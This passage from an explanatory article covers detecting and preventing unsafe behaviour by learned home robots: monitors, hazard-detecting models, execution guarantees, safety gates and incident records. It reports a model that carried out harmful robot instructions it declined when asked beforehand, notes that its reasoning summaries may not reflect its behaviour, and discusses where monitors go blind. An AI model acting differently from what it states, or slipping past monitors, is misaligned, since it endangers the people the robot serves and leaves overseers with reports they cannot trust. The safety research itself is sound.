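In another experiment, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle, either by sliding it or by picking it up. Twice as many demonstrations showed sliding as picking up. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which the robot couldn't see, and sliding failed every time. After *CUPID* removed many of the sliding demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. It still couldn't tell how the weight was distributed, but it more often picked the bin up, which worked anyway.

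Both repairs worked because the right behaviour was already in the data. If no recording shows the robot stopping, removing the worst ones won't teach it to wait. Engineers can use the method to find out that they need new recordings, but they have to work out for themselves what to record. Agia and colleagues also note that the calculation takes about as much computation as training the policy, that the estimates can be noisy when there are few attempts, and that engineers must choose how many demonstrations to remove.

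### Conditions nobody has listed

In all these tests, testers can vary only the conditions somebody has thought of, and even known conditions may be left out. Chang and colleagues collected 57 possible hazards from safety standards and insurance surveys and kept 17. They dropped some because a robot arm couldn't cause them, and others because objects in their simulator have no temperature, contents or damage. They lost hygiene entirely because the simulator couldn't show dirt. Standards and surveys also mostly record accidents that have already happened to people, and a robot may cause harm in new ways.

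Carers know many conditions that aren't in any standard. A nurse looking at the medication table might add that some tablets need food, that others are dangerous to crush, and that Mr Reed hides pills in his cheek when he is upset. Engineers will learn some of these conditions by asking her what she checks. They may learn more by asking about the last time she decided not to give somebody a tablet, because a particular occasion is easier to remember than a general rule. They can also show her recordings of the robot and ask her to stop the video whenever she feels uneasy. They should also ask relatives and residents, who see different things.

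Comparing two people's lists gives a rough estimate of how many items both missed. Suppose the nurse names 12 conditions and Mr Reed's daughter names 10, with 8 in common. The nurse found 8 of the daughter's 10, or 80%. If that is her usual rate, her 12 are 80% of a total of 15. The two women have named 14 between them, so about one is missing. This estimate assumes that they made their lists independently. People who care for the same man tend to overlook the same things, so the number missing is probably higher.

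Some conditions won't appear on any list because carers respond to them without noticing. Engineers could look for these by giving carers the paired test. They would change one detail of a staged scene at a time, including details they think are irrelevant, and watch whether the nurse does anything differently. If she pauses over the new brand of tablet, they can ask her why. She may say it is larger than the old one and Mr Reed has choked on large tablets before. In that case, the brand belongs in the other column of the table.

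## Detecting the failure during use

No test before use can cover a condition nobody has thought of, so some robots will enter homes with this fault. Engineers can add a monitor, a program that runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm or stops the robot when something seems wrong. *Physical AI* distinguishes between noticing a problem, withholding the command, and recovering afterwards. Noticing a problem doesn't prevent a burn unless the robot also withholds the command, and the baby still needs to be fed after the robot stops safely.

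Most monitors work from the policy's own inputs, such as camera images and joint positions, along with its planned movements and the numbers inside its network. Suppose the robot has no thermometer and picks up a bottle at 60 °C. The kitchen looks familiar, the arm moves smoothly, and the policy may be confident too, because it is repeating a movement it has learned well. If nothing the monitor receives depends on the temperature, then

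$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{hot milk}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{cool milk}).$$

A monitor that can't distinguish hot bottles from cool ones will catch only 5% of the hot ones if it gives a false alarm for 5% of the cool ones. A more sophisticated program can't do better without another input, or at least an indirect clue such as steam.

### Novelty and confidence

Novelty detectors measure how unlike the training data a situation is, so engineers can build one without recordings of failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) applies this idea to the features $z$ in the last layer of a policy's network. If the features have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ in the training data, the distance is

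$$D^2 = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu),$$

which for a single number is its squared distance from the mean in standard deviations.

Such a detector could catch hot milk if the robot had a thermometer. Suppose the readings in 500 recorded feeds averaged 37 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. A reading of 60 °C would be 46 standard deviations away, so a detector that used the raw readings would raise the alarm. A detector that used the last layer might miss it, because a policy that learned to ignore the thermometer need not pass the reading on to that layer.

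The raw detector would also flag milk at 34 °C, which is too cool to burn anyone. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, found detectors similarly mistaking unfamiliarity for failure in a simulated task where two robots closed a box. Three detectors that compared images with those from earlier successes raised an alarm in every successful run with a box of unfamiliar size.

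A policy's confidence isn't a reliable guide either, because imitation doesn't train a policy to predict whether it will succeed. *CalVLA* (2026) therefore trains confidence on task outcomes. The resulting scores separated failures from successes better than several alternatives, but not clearly better than a simple linear formula applied to the network's features. Average task success also fell. If engineers counted every bottle that reached the baby's mouth as a success, this training would make the robot more confident about feeding hot milk.

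### Consistency and progress

Many robots plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. Agia's monitor, Sentinel (unrelated to the logical rules of the same name), measures how much the overlapping parts disagree and adds up the disagreement:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i} \hat D(\bar\pi_i, \tilde\pi_{i+1}).$$

Here $\bar\pi_i$ and $\tilde\pi_{i+1}$ are the old and new probabilities of the same future movements, and $\hat D$ is the distance between them. A robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right quickly builds up a high score. Engineers set the alarm threshold from successful runs, which limits false alarms to a chosen rate in similar conditions.

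This check was 96% accurate in the box-closing task, but it caught only 44% of failures in which the robots stuck to a bad plan. To catch those, Agia gave a vision-language model the video so far and asked it whether the task was progressing. The two checks together caught 93% of such failures. When a real robot pushed a chair, they caught all ten failures and gave one false alarm in ten successful runs.

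Neither check would detect that the milk is too hot, because the robot's plans agree and moving the bottle towards the baby's mouth looks like progress. The progress check could even flag the right behaviour as a failure, since a robot that stood the bottle in cold water for a minute might appear to have stalled.

### Limits on motor commands

Engineers often check that each motor command stays within set positions and speeds. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, May 2026) examined whether signals from such checks predict failure in 450 simulated runs of three types of policy. The scores below give the probability that a randomly chosen failed run shows more of the signal than a randomly chosen successful one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

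| Signal | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed violations | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Jerky movement | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Reversals of direction | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

Gupta concludes that no single monitor works for all models and that engineers must match the monitor to the type of policy. Reversals did fairly well on all three models, but Gupta calculated every signal over a whole run, so the scores don't show that a monitor could have given a warning in time. ACT failed in 38% of runs, and its speed violations didn't help identify which ones. Gupta adds that a monitor that checks only actions can't detect a valid movement towards the wrong target. The hot milk case is even harder to detect, because the robot moves correctly towards the right target.

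Yu and colleagues built a robot that used a thermal camera to tell hot bottles from cold ones. They also gave it a filter that adjusts any movement about to cause a collision. The filter uses the positions of the arm and the obstacles but not temperatures, so it would prevent the robot from hitting the baby with the bottle but not from feeding the baby scalding milk.

### Separate models that look for hazards

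A separate model can judge whether the next action is dangerous in the current scene. In *HomeGuard*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one that works in two stages. Given a picture and an instruction, it first draws boxes around the objects the robot will handle and around anything nearby that could make the action dangerous. It then judges the risk from what is in the boxes. The training data contain 10,257 dangerous scenes and 5,710 safe ones, many of them edited pairs, such as the same microwave with a metal bowl in one picture and a ceramic bowl in the other. Training also rewarded the model for placing its boxes accurately.

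The researchers tested it on 512 dangerous scenes and 272 safe ones.

| Model | Dangerous scenes flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Safe scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HomeGuard, larger version | 91.0% | 74.9% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5% | 61.0% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.0% | 39.4% | 55.2% |

HomeGuard's warnings also raised a small planner's safe completion rate on IS-Bench from 29.5% to 45.7%. The model works from single images, and Lu and colleagues have not yet tested it on a physical robot. It can infer an object's temperature only from what an ordinary image shows, so it might detect steam but miss that a closed bottle is at 60 °C.

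In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller models to judge a picture together with a proposed action. Their 15,100 examples include scenes where a hazard is present but the action avoids it. For instance, watering a plant above a power strip is dangerous, but moving the strip away is not. On 329 real scenes, the two models judged the risk correctly 52% and 54% of the time. The best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was correct 58% of the time, and people scored 86% on a sample. Gemini also flagged 83% of the harmless scenes as risky.

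EMBGuard would probably miss hot milk as well. Its seven types of risk include fire and contamination but not scalds, and Choi and colleagues note that it can't detect hazards the camera doesn't capture. It also needs a written description of the action, so it doesn't apply directly to a policy that outputs movements.

Engineers can also ask the model that controls the robot whether it would carry out an instruction before letting it act. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra control of a robot arm and three harmful instructions, such as "put the knife in the toy basket", five times each. The model never refused, and it completed the harm four times. It mentioned the harm in only three of the 464 decisions it made while acting. When a program first asked it whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined the harmful instructions all 15 times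 and accepted all 15 harmless requests.

This takes one extra call to the model, but each instruction named the place where a child or pet would meet the danger, and "feed the baby" gives no such clue. Grover asked the question only about the start of each task, when a baby's milk might still be in the fridge. A more specific question just before the feed, such as "how do you know this milk is cool enough?", might lead the model to detect that it lacks this information.

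### The execution guarantee

Another approach is to let the robot act only where its policy works well. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) call this an execution guarantee in *To Do or Not to Do*. They look for a region $S$ of robot positions from which a policy achieves its best success rate despite minor changes in the scene. The robot shouldn't start outside $S$.

To find the region, they take the positions of the robot's hand in the demonstrations and generate many similar ones. For each position $x$, they calculate a visibility score $V(x)$, which falls as the target moves away from the centre of the camera's view. They also render what the camera would show from there and measure how closely it resembles the training images, using the policy's own vision network. This gives a recognisability score $R(x)$. The combined score is

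$$h(x) = V(x)\,R(x).$$

The paper puts the edge of the region at $h = 0$, but neither score can be negative, so in practice engineers need a small positive cut-off.

While the robot works, a recovery controller changes the policy's movements as little as possible to keep the hand inside $S$. It can do this if, at every point on the edge of $S$, some movement takes the hand inwards or along the edge. A real robot sorting sweets succeeded in 87% of 50 runs with the controller and 60% without it. When the researchers changed the starting position, disturbed the robot and added distracting objects, the same type of policy succeeded 84% of the time with the controller and 42% without it.

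The guarantee assumes that nothing new blocks the view of the target. It doesn't cover whether the robot can grasp an object, and Ahmed and colleagues leave moving targets, which would include a baby's mouth, for future work. They also write the guarantee as a formula in which a robot that stays inside $S$ always reaches its goal, but an 87% success rate supports only the weaker guarantee that the policy performs as well as it can.

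Maximizing task success doesn't ensure the person's safety. In the bottle example, $x$ describes the position of the robot's hand, so it is the same whether the milk is at 37 °C or 60 °C. If the goal is a bottle in the baby's mouth, the controller helps the robot reach that goal at either temperature. The guarantee also doesn't limit the harm when the robot fails. Dropping a sweet and knocking a baby's head would each count as one failure.

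Momotaz Begum's project on robots that help older people at home takes "don't act if you are not sure" as a principle. In the project's slides, *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, Begum, Arthanat and LaRoche also list as open questions what else makes a policy safe for its users and how to extract the safety constraints that people put into demonstrations without stating them.

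### Measuring the condition

A software rule that measures the milk's temperature and blocks feeding above a set limit still works if the policy misuses the thermometer, because the rule doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. In *HEARTH*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot thermal images, which raised its success at choosing between identical objects by temperature from 35% to 75%, but it still chose wrong one time in four.

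Infrared cameras measure only surface temperature, and the outside of a bottle can be cooler than the milk. *ThermoAct* describes an earlier system that estimated an object's temperature with an infrared camera and then measured it by touch. For a feed, the second measurement should be of the milk itself.

The timing of the check matters too. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot safety, requires a skill's conditions to hold at the moment the skill starts:

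$$\mathbf{G}(\text{FeedStarts} \rightarrow \text{MilkCool}).$$

The attempt to feed still counts as a failure even if a later reading shows that the milk has cooled. The rule should require a recent reading from the same bottle and block the feed if there is none.

A safety margin allows for thermometer errors. Suppose the limit is 40 °C and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the robot feeds only when the reading is below 38 °C, it will let through milk at 40 °C about 2.3% of the time and hold back safe milk at 37 °C about 16% of the time. Averaging four independent readings reduces these figures to about 0.003% and 2.3%. Holding back safe milk does little harm, because the robot can cool the bottle slightly and measure again.

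Some conditions need checking throughout the act. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that gives each approved task a contract with three kinds of condition. Guards must hold before a particular action, invariants must hold throughout, and abort conditions stop the robot. In a bottle feed, the milk's temperature would be a guard, and a cough would be an abort condition. But SafeGate responds to any violation by halting and rejecting all further actions, so the contract would have to specify that the robot withdraws the bottle first.

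### Asking the carer

When the robot can't measure a condition, such as whether Mr Reed is too drowsy to swallow his tablet, it has to ask somebody. SafeGate can approve a command, reject it, or ask for missing information. In Obi and colleagues' test of 230 commands, it approved 92.8% of the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones. It asked needlessly about 4.8% of the safe commands, compared with 48.2% for GPT-4o and 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, it asked about only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, while GPT-4o asked about 91.3%.

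Whether a question is worth asking depends on the stakes. If one bottle in 167 is too hot and the carer always answers correctly, asking about every bottle is worthwhile when preventing one burn matters more than avoiding 167 interruptions, as it would to most parents.

The carer may not keep answering carefully, though. The correct answer would be "yes" about 166 times for every "no", so pressing "yes" could easily become a habit. Her confirmation would then look like a check without working as one. If she approved half of the hot bottles without testing the milk, the baby would get one about every two months. Asking her to type in a temperature might help, though she could also type "37" out of habit. It is better for the robot to measure what it can and ask her only about the rest.

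### False alarms and late warnings

False alarms encourage the same habit. Suppose a monitor detected hot milk as accurately as HomeGuard detects visible dangers, flagging 91% of hot bottles and 13.1% of cool ones. In 167 feeds, it would give about 22 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct ones. The family would get five or six false alarms a week and a correct one about once a month, and might well switch the monitor off.

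Needless action can also be a failure. *HomeLoop* (2026), a benchmark for home robots, penalises both missed and wrongful interventions. In one scene, a robot fails by switching off a stove while the resident is there, because it could have looked first.

A warning is more useful if it correctly identifies the danger. Choi and colleagues gave planners warnings at risky moments in IS-Bench. The planners chose a suitable precaution 90.4% of the time when the warning named the right hazard and type of risk, but only 28.4% of the time when both were wrong.

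Even a correct warning can come too late. The table shows how far a bottle moving at 40 cm a second would travel during one check. The check times were measured on different computers, so the comparison is rough.

| Check | Time | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule on the robot | 0.004 s | 0.2 cm |
| EMBGuard, larger version | 0.7 s | 29 cm |
| Call to a general model | 1.4 s | 56 cm |
| HomeGuard, larger version | 9.8 s | 3.9 m |
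| GPT-4o watching a video | 14 s | 5.6 m |

The first and third times come from *RA-RT* (2026), a system in which a general model plans ahead and attaches a condition to the next action. The robot itself checks the condition and skips the action if the condition isn't met. This works well for a thermometer reading, which a simple program can compare with a limit.

Slow checks are still useful before a feed, because the robot can wait ten seconds before it moves the bottle, but they are of little use once the baby starts coughing. Benchmarks can hide this problem. *HomeLoop*, for example, pauses its simulated world while the model prepares a response.

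### What an incident record must contain

If a baby gets burned during a feed, investigators need to find out whether the robot copied the feeding motions without checking the temperature or failed in some other way. SafeGate records the time of each violation, the action, and the condition that failed. But if nobody listed temperature as a condition, the record of the burn will contain no violations.

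A fuller record should include the temperature of the milk, measured independently and soon after the feed, because the bottle cools. The robot should save everything it sensed, the instruction, its planned and actual movements, and the result of every check, all timed by the same clock. It should also save each question it asks the carer, her answer, and how long she took to reply.

The company must also keep the exact version of the policy. Investigators can then run a paired test by replaying the saved inputs with the thermometer reading changed from 60 °C to 37 °C. They should repeat the test many times, since many policies choose their movements partly at random.

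| What the record shows | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The robot received no temperature, and no rule or question covered it | It copied the feed without access to the condition |
| The thermometer read 60 °C, and the policy also feeds when replayed at 37 °C | The policy ignored the condition |
| The thermometer read 60 °C, and the policy holds back when investigators edit out the bib | The policy relied on the wrong cue |
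| The thermometer read 37 °C, but the milk was at 60 °C | The sensor gave a false reading |
| The carer answered "yes" within half a second | She probably approved the feed without testing the milk |

More than one row can apply. For example, a policy that feeds because of the bib will also feed at both temperatures, so investigators should vary other details before settling on a cause. They shouldn't rely on the model's own explanation. Grover warns that summaries of a model's reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The training recordings are better evidence. If the carer fed the baby in every recording, the policy could have learned to feed without learning the condition.

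Robots should also keep records of feeds that cause no harm. A baby who turns away from a hot bottle avoids a burn, but the robot has still made the mistake of offering it. If the robot logs the milk's temperature at every feed, the company can compare how often it offers hot and cool milk, and may discover the fault before anyone gets hurt.
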